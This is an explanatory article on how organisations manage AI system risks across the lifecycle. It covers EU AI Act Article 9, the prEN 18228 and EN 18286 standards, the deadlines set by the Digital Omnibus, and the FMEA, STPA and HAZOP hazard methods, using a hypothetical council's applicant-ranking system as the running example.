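# How organisations manage the risks of AI systems across the lifecycle: hazard analysis, misuse analysis, and the assignment and documentation of duties

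## What is AI risk management?

AI risk management is the work an organisation does to find out how an AI system could harm people, decide what to do about it, and keep those judgements up to date from first design to retirement. The organisation writes down what the system is for, looks for ways it could cause harm, and judges how likely and how serious that harm would be. It then changes the system or the way people use it. After release, it checks whether its judgements were correct. It keeps records throughout so that an outsider can later see who decided what, and why.

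*AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard (prEN 18228) from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, defines risk management as the "systematic and continuous application" of policies, procedures and practices to analysing, evaluating, controlling and monitoring risk. The wording can still change. The German standards body's listing for the draft, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), shows that its public enquiry ran until 11 November 2026.

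### The basic terms

In a hypothetical example, a vendor sells a city council an AI system that ranks job applicants. The council uses it to shortlist from 10,000 applicants a year. Its recruiters mostly read the top of the ranking, so a low rank is much like a rejection. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the vendor is the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The council is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

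Suppose the system learned during training to mark down applicants with career gaps. That learned penalty is a *hazard*, a potential source of harm, but it hurts nobody while the system is unused. When the system ranks a woman who once took time off work through illness, she is in a *hazardous situation*, meaning circumstances that expose a person to a hazard. The system ranks her low, and she misses the shortlist because the recruiters stop reading before they reach her name. The *harm* is that she loses a chance of work and, because the reason is connected with her health, also loses equal treatment.

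Harm has a broad meaning here. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), another draft standard, applies the term to injury or damage to health, interference with a person's fundamental rights (such as non-discrimination), and damage to property or the environment. A note adds that harm can be immaterial, including psychological and economic harm.

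*Risk* is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Safety aspects — Guidelines for their inclusion in standards* (2014), usually known as Guide 51 and published by the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, explains that the probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether an event turns the hazard into harm, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. For the council, these are how many applicants have a career gap, how often the penalty pushes one of them below the point where recruiters stop reading, and whether a rejected applicant could find out and ask for a second look. Only some of this is visible in the software. If the council's recruiters read every application, the same flawed system would carry a lower risk.

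Severity does not have to be expressed as a number. For risks to fundamental rights, CEN-CENELEC's quality management draft lists the factors to consider: the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether it can be remedied, and whether it affects children or others whom the system puts at disproportionate risk.

A *risk control* is any measure that lowers a risk or keeps it within a set limit. The vendor could retrain the system to ignore gaps, and the council could tell its recruiters to read further down the list. Some risk will remain, because the retrained system might still infer a gap from a graduation date and a short list of jobs, and a recruiter in a hurry might still stop at the first page. The risk that remains with the controls in place is the *residual risk*. Every product carries some residual risk, so ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls it a misunderstanding to take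 "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, as the public often does.

### Once round the process

Risk management is a series of steps that organisations repeat. ISO/IEC Guide 51 lists five steps. Article 9 of the AI Act, whose current text is on the European Commission's website, lists four, and prEN 18228 divides the work more finely. The order is much the same in all three.

The provider first defines the *intended purpose*, which is the use it says the system is meant for, including the context and conditions. Both the instructions and the sales material count towards this. If the vendor's brochure advertises a system for hiring at every level, then senior posts are part of the intended purpose, even if the engineers did not have them in mind. The provider also considers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that can be predicted from human behaviour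 or interaction with other systems. For example, a council manager might use the system to rank current staff and choose whom to make redundant.

The next step is to search for hazards, and engineers and social scientists have developed several methods for doing this. In Guide 51, the analyst starts by identifying the likely users and everyone else the product affects. In recruitment, recruiters use the ranking, and it affects applicants, who usually don't see it. CEN-CENELEC's quality management draft uses a recruitment system like this as an example, and describes consulting workers and their representatives as essential for knowing which impacts to investigate.

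The provider then estimates and evaluates each risk. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019) treats these as separate steps. Estimation assigns values to the probability and severity of a harm. Evaluation compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk. CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

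When a risk is too high, the provider first tries to change the design, then adds protective measures, and finally gives users information. ISO/IEC Guide 51 gives this order because safeguards built into the product tend to keep working, whereas even well-designed guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions. Article 9 has the same order. For the career-gap penalty, the vendor would first try to remove it from the system. If some of it remained, the vendor might add a check that sends low-ranked applicants with gaps to a human reader. A warning in the manual would add to these measures but could not replace them.

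A control can also cause new harm. If the vendor removes all dates from applications, the system can no longer detect employment gaps, but it also can't measure length of experience, so applicants whose main strength is long service may rank lower. The provider therefore has to reassess the whole system after each change.

Someone must then judge the remaining, or residual, risk. Article 9 requires both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk to be acceptable. The overall risk can be unacceptable even when the risk from each hazard is acceptable. For example, small penalties for a career gap, a foreign degree and an unusual CV layout might each look tolerable, but one applicant might receive all three.

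Once the system is in use, the provider collects information about it and uses that information to update the analysis. For example, if the council starts to recruit for part-time posts, more applicants may have employment gaps. The old estimate of the risk would then be out of date, and the provider would repeat the analysis.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The recruiters' habit of reading only the top of the list is partly outside the vendor's control, because the vendor can design for it and warn about it, but only the council can change it.

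### From conception to retirement

CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228 defines the life cycle as running from conception through retirement, and divides it at the point when the provider first markets the system or puts it into service. Providers choose their own stages within it. The table shows the risk work at each stage, using the stages in CEN-CENELEC's quality management draft, with retirement as a separate stage.

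| Stage | Main risk work | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | Define the intended purpose; decide whether to build | The vendor considers whether a simple check of required qualifications would do the job with fewer hazards than a ranking |
| Design and development | Find hazards, estimate and evaluate risks, choose controls | The vendor discovers the career-gap penalty and retrains the system |
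| Verification and validation | Test the controls against limits set beforehand | The vendor submits pairs of applications that differ only in a career gap and compares their ranks |
| Deployment | Tell the deployer about remaining risks; fit the controls to the workplace | The council trains its recruiters and decides how far down the list they must read |
| Operation and monitoring | Collect information, review it, repeat the analysis | The vendor and the council examine complaints and compare who reaches the shortlist |
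| Retirement | End the use; destroy or archive data | The council switches to another way of shortlisting, and the vendor deals with the stored applications |

Organisations have the most freedom at the stages in the early rows. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, notes in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that organisations can begin to identify risks at a system's inception. At that stage, the vendor can still drop the idea of a ranking at little cost. After the council has rebuilt its hiring around the product, dropping the ranking is expensive for both of them.

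### Why safeguards during use are not enough

A *runtime control* is a technical safeguard that acts while the system is in use. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) lists output filters, real-time monitoring and fail-safe triggers as examples, and distinguishes them from design-time safeguards such as constraints on data. Many systems need this kind of risk control, but it cannot replace the risk management process used to select it.

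One reason is that a filter acts only on what someone thought to filter. The council's system produces an ordered list of names, so a filter that scans for offensive language will find none, and no single list looks wrong. The career-gap penalty shows up only when someone compares many applicants with gaps to many without. A monitor could make that comparison every week, but only if hazard analysis had already identified career gaps as a possible problem and someone had arranged to record them.

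People, rather than filters or other software inside the product, have to decide whether the vendor should have built it, whether the council may use it for senior posts, and how much harm to applicants is tolerable. Suppose a monitor raises an alert whenever applicants with gaps in their CVs reach the shortlist at less than half the rate of everyone else. Someone chose that threshold, and presumably had a reason for accepting a disparity just short of it. Someone else has to receive the alert and have the authority to stop the ranking, or the alert will have no effect.

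According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most safety-related failures stem partly from problems in the frameworks that organisations use to identify and address risks, as well as from flaws in system design. It also describes audits of organisational safety as uncommon in AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on past technological disasters to argue that safety depends on people, organisations, incentives and environments together. Its recommendations include senior roles for safety staff, traceable processes and critical self-examination after near misses, which it says can improve safety but never solve it. This argument from other industries is a good reason to examine the organisation as well as the software, but it cannot show how much harm the same measures would prevent in AI.

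### Risk to people and risk to the organisation

prEN 18228 deals only with risks to people, such as a job applicant's lost chance of work. CEN-CENELEC states in its scope that the document is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". That excludes the risk to a council of fines, lawsuits and bad press, which may well be what its finance director means by the risk of an AI system. Damage to property, the environment or infrastructure is covered where it can affect people's health, safety or rights.

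The two kinds of risk often overlap, since harm to applicants can lead to a fine for the council. But applicants who miss a shortlist rarely learn why, so the penalty on career gaps could continue for years at no cost to the council. A manager who considered only the council's exposure might therefore give it a low priority. The two risks can also need different remedies. A contract that makes the vendor pay any fine protects the council but does not reduce the harm to applicants.

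The confusion arises because AI risk management descends from two traditions that use the same words. The first is product safety. ISO/IEC Guide 51 is advice for people who write safety standards. Its earlier edition, *Safety aspects — Guidelines for their inclusion in standards* (1999), already covered a product's complete life cycle and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO 14971, the medical device standard, applies the same thinking to products such as implants and diagnostic software, and expressly excludes "business risk management". Much of prEN 18228 follows ISO 14971 closely, including the sequence of main steps.

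The other tradition is enterprise risk management, whose best-known standard is ISO 31000. The standard defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk" (quoted in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*). Risk here is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the effect can be good or bad, so the chance that a new product sells better than planned counts as a risk. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) applies this approach to AI and describes the purpose of risk management as creating and protecting value. Organisations that follow it should consider a system's impact on stakeholders and seek dialogue with them, but the overall process serves the organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC also warn in the guidance that standards define "risk" in significantly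 different ways, which often causes confusion.

European lawmakers chose the product-safety meaning. The European Commission's webinar slides, *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), match the Act's definition of risk to Guide 51 and contrast it with the "effect of uncertainty". They also list the definition of risk and the focus on organisations among the points where existing international AI standards differ from the Act. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) draws the same contrast between harm to people and broad organisational objectives. A company that already runs an ISO 31000 programme may therefore have a thorough risk register that contains no analysis of harm to applicants.

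However, Guide 51 and ISO 14971 define harm as damage to health, property or the environment, which leaves out fundamental rights. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a Joint Research Centre analysis, which found that including fundamental rights is unique among EU product standards of this family and creates new difficulties for the bodies that check whether products comply. A safety engineer trained on medical devices would know how to record a faulty pump, but might not know how to record the harm to the woman who missed the council's shortlist, because she has no physical injury.

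## What do laws and standards require, and from when?

Article 9 of the EU AI Act makes the process described above a legal duty for providers of *high-risk AI systems*, which are subject to the Act's main set of requirements. These include recruitment systems, so in the hiring example the duty falls on the vendor, as the provider. A 2026 amendment postponed the starting date for recruitment systems to 2 December 2027. The European standard that would spell out how to comply is still a draft.

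### What Article 9 requires

The European Commission flags the passages that the amendment changed in its published text of the Act as of 27 July 2026. None of Article 9's ten paragraphs is flagged, so lawmakers postponed the duty without rewriting it.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to set up, run, document and maintain a risk management system, meaning an organised process for managing risk. A provider that analysed its product well but kept no records would not meet this requirement.

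Paragraph 2 describes a continuous process, with regular reviews, over the whole life cycle. It has four steps:

- (a) identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights in normal use, meaning use for the intended purpose;
- (b) estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- (c) evaluate further risks that come to light through post-market monitoring, the provider's planned collection of information after release;
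- (d) adopt targeted measures against the risks found in step (a).

Misuse first appears in step (b), but step (d) refers back only to step (a), so read literally, it would require the provider to control only the risks of normal use. Paragraph 5 suggests a wider duty, because it refers to reducing the risks that the provider identified and evaluated under paragraph 2 as a whole. A careful provider would follow the wider reading.

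Paragraph 3, the limit described earlier, excludes risks that the provider cannot address. The Act covers some of these through separate duties on deployers, including the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27.

Under paragraph 4, the provider must consider interactions between the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, logging, human oversight and accuracy. For instance, logging every ranking would help the vendor notice if the system penalised career gaps, but would also mean storing more personal data about applicants.

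Paragraph 5 contains the order of measures and the test for residual risk described earlier, and sets no numerical limit. It also requires the provider to consider what knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and to offer training where appropriate. The council's recruiters know about hiring but probably not about statistics, so a manual that reports only error rates would not help them much.

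Paragraphs 6 to 8 require the provider to test the system, both to choose the right measures and to check that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. The provider can test at any point in development but must do some testing before release, and it may also test in real-world conditions under separate rules. It must define its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" beforehand. For example, the vendor might decide that in 95 of every 100 test pairs, an application with a career gap must rank within ten places of an otherwise identical one without a gap. If it chose the limit after running the test, it could pick one that the system had already met.

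Paragraph 9 requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. This would matter if the council used the ranking to choose 17-year-old apprentices. The wording is fairly weak because it doesn't prescribe a particular test or safeguard.

Under Article 9(10), companies that other EU laws already require to manage risk internally may make the Article 9 work part of their existing procedures. A manufacturer of medical devices therefore does not need two parallel processes, but it would still have to add whatever its existing process leaves out, such as an analysis of discrimination.

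### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the current dates. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and final adoption followed on 29 June, according to the law firm Cooley. The EU published the regulation in its legal gazette, the Official Journal, on 24 July.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
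|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus moves most duties for AI in machines into the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add matching safety requirements to that law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how makers of products listed in Annex I can combine the Act's requirements with their existing procedures.

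According to the regulation's preamble, lawmakers postponed the original date because the standards and guidance that providers were meant to rely on were late, and member states were late in setting up the required national authorities. They concluded that keeping the date would have raised costs too much. In 2024 the JRC had already reported that committees were struggling to agree on what new standards to write and how much each should cover.

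The Commission first proposed linking the starting dates to the availability of standards. The final text instead sets fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but will apply even if the standards are not ready.

The delay means that the people the Act is supposed to protect must wait longer for some of its protections. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities warned that postponement could weaken the protection of fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were still urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement. In the hiring example, about 13,000 people apply during a 16-month delay. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to them, but Article 9 does not require the vendor to have analysed the ranking's risks during that time.

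Missing standards are also a weaker reason to wait than they first seem. Following a standard is voluntary, and Article 9 already lists the steps, so providers could have begun without one. However, they could not have been certain that the authorities would accept their methods and their judgement of acceptable risk. That uncertainty is a real problem for a small company, but it is as much a reason to publish guidance quickly as it is to wait.

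Systems already on the market get further relief. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design, which brings in the full set of duties. This gives vendors a reason not to remove the career-gap penalty, since leaving it in place keeps them outside Article 9 and redesigning the system might bring them under the Act.

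The relief is temporary for systems intended for public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This deadline would apply to the vendor in the example because it sells to a city council. A competitor that sold an old, unchanged product only to private employers would have no deadline.

### How harmonised standards work

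A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, these standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards for AI. National standards bodies comment and vote on the drafts, and the Commission then decides whether to cite each finished standard in the Official Journal.

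Citation gives the standard its legal effect. From then on, a provider that follows it has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities assume the system meets the relevant legal requirements. The European Commission's 2025 request for AI standards limits the presumption to requirements covered by the cited standard, or by the cited part of it. An authority can still show that the system breaks the law. A provider with the presumption would not have to defend its choice of method from scratch, but it would need evidence that it had used the method properly.

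### EN 18286 and prEN 18228

The first standard to reach this point under the AI Act is EN 18286:2026. It covers the *quality management system*, the documented policies, roles and procedures a provider uses to make sure its systems meet their legal requirements. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the draft failed its public enquiry in January 2026. Too few national members voted for it, and those in favour represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry also drew 1,288 comments, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London to settle disputes over them.

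The formal vote on the revised text closed on 11 June, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the standard. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the text's adoption to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, to 14 October.

The presumption covers only the provisions that the annex lists. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* singles out Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Its claim that the standard "changes everything" is an overstatement. A vendor that follows EN 18286 has a recognised way to organise its procedures, but it must still show separately that it meets Article 9.

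prEN 18228 is the draft European standard on risk management. CEN-CENELEC opened the enquiry on it on 7 May 2026. National consultation deadlines varied. SFS's *prEN 18228* (2026) gives 9 July for Finland, four months before the German deadline. In the summer, the catalogue entry listed 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. EN 18286 was cited about three months after its adoption. If prEN 18228 takes as long, providers of recruitment systems could rely on it from about July 2027, five months before their duties begin. Another failed enquiry could use up that margin.

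CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that an AI standard can skip the formal vote if its enquiry succeeds. The committee then leaves the enquiry comments for the next version. This saves time, but if a trade union or consumer group finds a real gap, the standard may still be published without fixing it.

Outsiders also find it hard to follow the drafting. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, followed a complaint that the public could not see JTC 21's agendas, minutes or membership. The Ombudsman called these significant issues, because harmonised standards form part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. The point is especially strong for prEN 18228, which will shape how companies decide how much interference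 with people's rights is acceptable.

### What prEN 18228 contains

CEN-CENELEC's public sample of the 71-page draft includes the table of contents, whose headings correspond closely to Article 9. The right-hand column below matches the headings to Article 9 by subject. The draft's Annex ZA sets out the official relationship to the Act.

| Clause | Subject | Closest part of Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
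| 4 | Management responsibilities, staff competence, risk acceptability criteria, risk management plan and file | Paragraphs 1 and 5 |
| 5 | How the process fits the life cycle | Paragraph 2 |
| 6 | Risk analysis: intended purpose, misuse, system characteristics, hazards, estimation | Paragraph 2(a) and (b) |
| 7 | Risk evaluation | Paragraph 2(b) |
| 8 | Testing: plan, real-world conditions, monitoring and reporting | Paragraphs 6 to 8 |
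| 9 | Risk control: order of measures, verification, residual risk | Paragraphs 2(d) and 5 |
| 10 | Overall residual risk | Paragraph 5 |
| 11 | Review of the risk management work | Paragraph 2 |
| 12 | Collecting and reviewing information before and after release, and acting on it | Paragraph 2(c) |

Clause 4 adds the most to the legal obligations, because it requires a policy and a process for deciding what "acceptable" means. It also gives top management a defined role.

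The annexes give examples of hazards, explain the main concepts and discuss fundamental rights. All are informative, meaning they offer guidance and add no requirements. One of them gives guidance on setting acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights. A provider could therefore depart from that guidance and still conform to the standard if it met the general requirements in clause 4.

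The draft also relies on another unfinished standard, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Some or all of its content counts as requirements of prEN 18228. JTC 21 is preparing further standards on accuracy, data quality and bias. The vendor would need several of these standards, because the career-gap penalty is a hazard, a bias and possibly a flaw in the training data.

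### How the ISO and NIST documents compare

Many companies already follow international standards. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counted 44 published standards from the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI in July 2026, with 48 more under development. Three of them deal with managing risk or impact. The fourth document in the table comes from NIST, the US government's standards agency.

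| Document | Who it addresses | Certifiable? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), AI management system | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Yes | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), guidance on AI risk management | Organisations that develop, deploy or use AI | No | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), AI system impact assessment | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | No | Voluntary |
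| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | No | Voluntary |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard most likely to cause confusion, because it comes with a certificate. The certificate shows that an auditor has examined how an organisation manages its AI work, but not that a particular ranking is fair to applicants. CEN and CENELEC have considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but ETUC notes that they do not intend it to be harmonised under the AI Act. Certification would therefore give a vendor no presumption of conformity. Some of the paperwork may still be useful, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the earlier draft of EN 18286, has an annex that matches its content to ISO/IEC 42001.

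ISO/IEC 42005 is closer to the council's concerns because it guides organisations in assessing how a system could affect individuals and society, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 applies the wider approach of enterprise risk management. The NIST framework groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It suggests outcomes for each function and leaves the methods to the organisation.

These documents are legally voluntary, but a contract can require an organisation to follow them. If the council's tender required certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor would need it to win the work. A law can also refer to a voluntary document, as one did in Colorado.

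### Binding duties outside the EU

The United States has no general federal law that requires private companies to manage the risks of ordinary AI systems, but federal agencies do have such duties. In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and they must stop using a system that falls short unless a senior official grants a waiver. These rules affect vendors mainly through their contracts with agencies.

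Colorado went further in 2024, with a law that covered private companies and included hiring. As passed, it required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments, and it named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for judging the programme. In August 2025 legislators could not agree on how to change the law's requirements, so they moved its starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 to leave time for another attempt. The 2024 text may therefore not reflect current duties, and a company with customers in Colorado needs to check the latest version.

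South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, including systems for hiring and loan decisions, to have a risk management plan, explain results as far as technically possible, arrange human supervision and keep records of their safety measures. The government announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 US dollars, while a company that breaches the EU's rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

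## How does an organisation find the hazards in an AI system?

Article 9 lets providers choose their own method of finding hazards. Most methods come from safety engineering, which has long used them on aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices. They all work in roughly the same way. A team describes the system in detail, then goes through the description with a fixed set of questions about what could go wrong.

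A team using *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) lists how each part or step can fail. A team using *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) studies how decisions and feedback among people and machines can lead to harm even when nothing breaks. The vendor and the council in the hiring example have reason to use both, because some hazards are faults in the ranking software and others come from how recruiters use it when it works correctly.

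### FMEA: how can each step fail?

Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s, at first on military equipment. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out a standard version:

1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of the process.
2. For each one, list the *failure modes*, the ways it can go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
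4. Identify the cause and score how likely the failure is to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. Identify any check that could reveal the failure, and score detection from 1 to 10. A score of 10 means that people are least likely to notice.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the *risk priority number*, which lies between 1 and 1,000.
7. Recommend actions, giving priority to the highest numbers.

Step 2 depends on imagination, so it helps to have prompts. In their analyses, Rismani and her co-authors sorted failures into four types. For example, a filter meant to remove sensitive data from a training set might do nothing (loss), miss some of the data (partial), remove harmless data as well (exceeding), or do something nobody planned (unintended).

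In the hiring example, the vendor might divide its product into five steps: receive an application, extract the facts, score them, sort the scores and display the list. Suppose it has already retrained the system to ignore career gaps, but suspects that a penalty survives in some unusual applications. It also knows about a minor fault in the display. The two rows might look like this:

| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
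|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Applicant loses marks for a career gap | Qualified applicant misses the shortlist | System infers the gap from other dates | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Display | Past jobs appear in the wrong order | Recruiter takes longer to read the application | Software misreads some date formats | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |

The vendor could add a monthly test that compares applications with and without gaps. If the test lowered the detection score in the first row from 8 to 3, the risk priority number would fall from 192 to 72, but applicants would be no better off until someone acted on the results.

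### Why the risk priority number can mislead

The two faults have the same number, although the career-gap penalty takes away somebody's chance of a job and the other fault delays a recruiter by a few seconds. A vendor that used only the number would have no reason to fix the penalty first.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) traces the problem to the scales. The scores only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. The products are also unevenly spread. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and some, such as 60, 72 and 120, can each come from 24 different combinations of scores.

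Small changes in the scores can also reverse the order. If the team raised both severity scores in the table by one point, the career-gap penalty would rise to 216 and the display fault to 256. The milder fault would then come first, because its severity is multiplied by larger numbers.

In practice, a less severe failure can receive a higher risk priority number than a more severe one. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre. Coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily, which can enlarge the treated area, had a severity of 5 and a risk priority number of 400. Overriding a failed check on the radiation dose had a severity of 9 but a risk priority number of only 360. A simple precaution is to review every failure with a high severity score, whatever its risk priority number.

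### STPA: how can harm arise when nothing breaks?

STPA grew out of work by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in the early 2000s. She argued that accidents in complex systems often come from interactions among people, software and equipment, so checking each component separately is not enough. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts the method to machine learning in a guide called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Analysts follow its four steps and then write safety requirements.

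**Step 1 is to name the losses and hazards.** A loss means losing anything the people involved value, including privacy or fair treatment. The guide suggests listing four to six losses, and no more than ten. The team then chooses which part of the system to study and lists two to six hazards within it. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. This is slightly narrower than the general meaning, a potential source of harm.

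In the council's case, the losses might include an applicant's fair chance at the job, an applicant's privacy, and the council's chance to hire a good candidate. One hazard would be that the process excludes a qualified applicant for a reason unrelated to the job.

**The second step is to draw who controls what.** The diagram has a box for each person, team or technical component that matters. Downward arrows show *control actions*, the ways one of these directs or limits another, and upward arrows show feedback. In the hiring example, the vendor trains and updates the ranking system, the council's HR manager sets the recruiters' deadlines, and the recruiters decide whose applications go forward.

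The ranking system is harder to place because officially it only advises the recruiters. But if the HR manager allows two days for 600 applications, the ranking decides in practice which ones anyone reads, so the team should draw it as a controller. Rismani and colleagues met the same problem with a hospital system that warns doctors of possible infection in premature babies. The system supports the doctors' decisions if they can choose whether to use it, but constrains those decisions if the hospital requires them to use it.

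The diagram also makes missing feedback easier to see. The council's recruiters find out how shortlisted applicants perform at interview, but neither they nor the vendor learn anything about the people whose applications the recruiters never opened.

**In step 3, the team tests each control action in four ways.** It asks whether harm could follow if someone does not take the action, takes it wrongly, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. The table applies these tests to one action by each controller, assuming that recruiters usually stop reading after the top 100.

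| How the action is unsafe | Recruiter reads an application in full | Ranking system places an applicant in the top 100 | Vendor updates the ranking system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Skips a qualified applicant in position 140 | Leaves out a qualified applicant with a career gap | Leaves a known penalty in place |
| Given wrongly | Looks only for reasons to confirm the low rank | Promotes someone who copied the wording of the job advert | Retrains the system on shortlists that the old ranking produced |
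| Wrong time or order | Reads it after filling the interview places | Ranks the applicant before a missing certificate arrives | Changes the system halfway through a recruitment round |
| Wrong duration | Gives it 20 seconds after spending ten minutes on others | Keeps the old position after the council changes the job description | Does not apply, because an update is a single event |

A full entry includes the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. For example, the recruiter does not read an application in full when a qualified applicant ranks below 100, so the process excludes that applicant for a reason unrelated to the job.

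**Step 4: work out how it could happen.** The guide suggests looking for two to five *loss scenarios* for each unsafe action. A recruiter might skip the applicant in position 140 for several reasons:

- The recruiter thinks a low rank means "unqualified", when it only means that the application looks less like past successful ones.
- The HR manager's deadline leaves no time to read further.
- Nobody has ever checked the low-ranked applications, so nobody knows that the ranking misses good people.

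The team can then turn each scenario into a requirement. The vendor could show the reason for a low score beside the rank. The HR manager could set a deadline that leaves time to read a random sample of 20 low-ranked applications before choosing whom to interview. The council could tell the vendor about any qualified people it finds in the sample.

An FMEA of the software could easily miss this hazard, because the sorting step works as its designers intended. Even if the vendor removed the career-gap penalty, the recruiter would still stop at position 100. On the other hand, STPA gives the team no particular reason to examine how the software reads dates, where the FMEA found the source of the penalty.

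### HAZOP and guide words

A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) is a method from the chemical industry. Engineers go through a plant section by section and combine what should happen in each with guide words such as "no", "less", "more", "late" and "other than". "No flow", for instance, prompts them to ask what would happen if a pipe became blocked. They record the causes, consequences and existing safeguards for each combination that makes sense.

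The same prompts work for a flow of data. Suppose the council's website sends applications to the ranking system. "Less" might mean that only the first page of each CV arrives. "More" might mean that dates of birth arrive as well, from the council's equality monitoring form. "Other than" might mean that the system receives applications for a different post.

HAZOP is useful for finding deviations that nobody has yet seen. But the team starts from the intended design, so it can overlook harm that the design itself causes. For example, if the vendor deliberately gave extra marks for unbroken employment, the system would be working as designed when it ranked people with career gaps lower.

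### What happened when researchers tried the methods on AI

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews about FMEA and STPA with 30 practitioners at six companies. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and none were safety engineers. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with them for ten minutes.

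The practitioners liked the structure both methods offered. They worried that FMEA did not prompt them to think about the people around a system. Some also found it hard to list a large model's functions for FMEA, because the model has no separate part for each function. With STPA, they were unsure where to draw the system's boundary. They also expected resistance at work, since companies reward product teams for launching products. One product manager thought companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person".

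These were first impressions, collected a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They record how the methods looked to newcomers, but are not evidence of how well the methods work. Rismani and colleagues also pointed out a limit that more practice would not remove. An analyst could use either method to make gender-classification software slightly safer, but not to settle whether anyone should automate that judgement at all.

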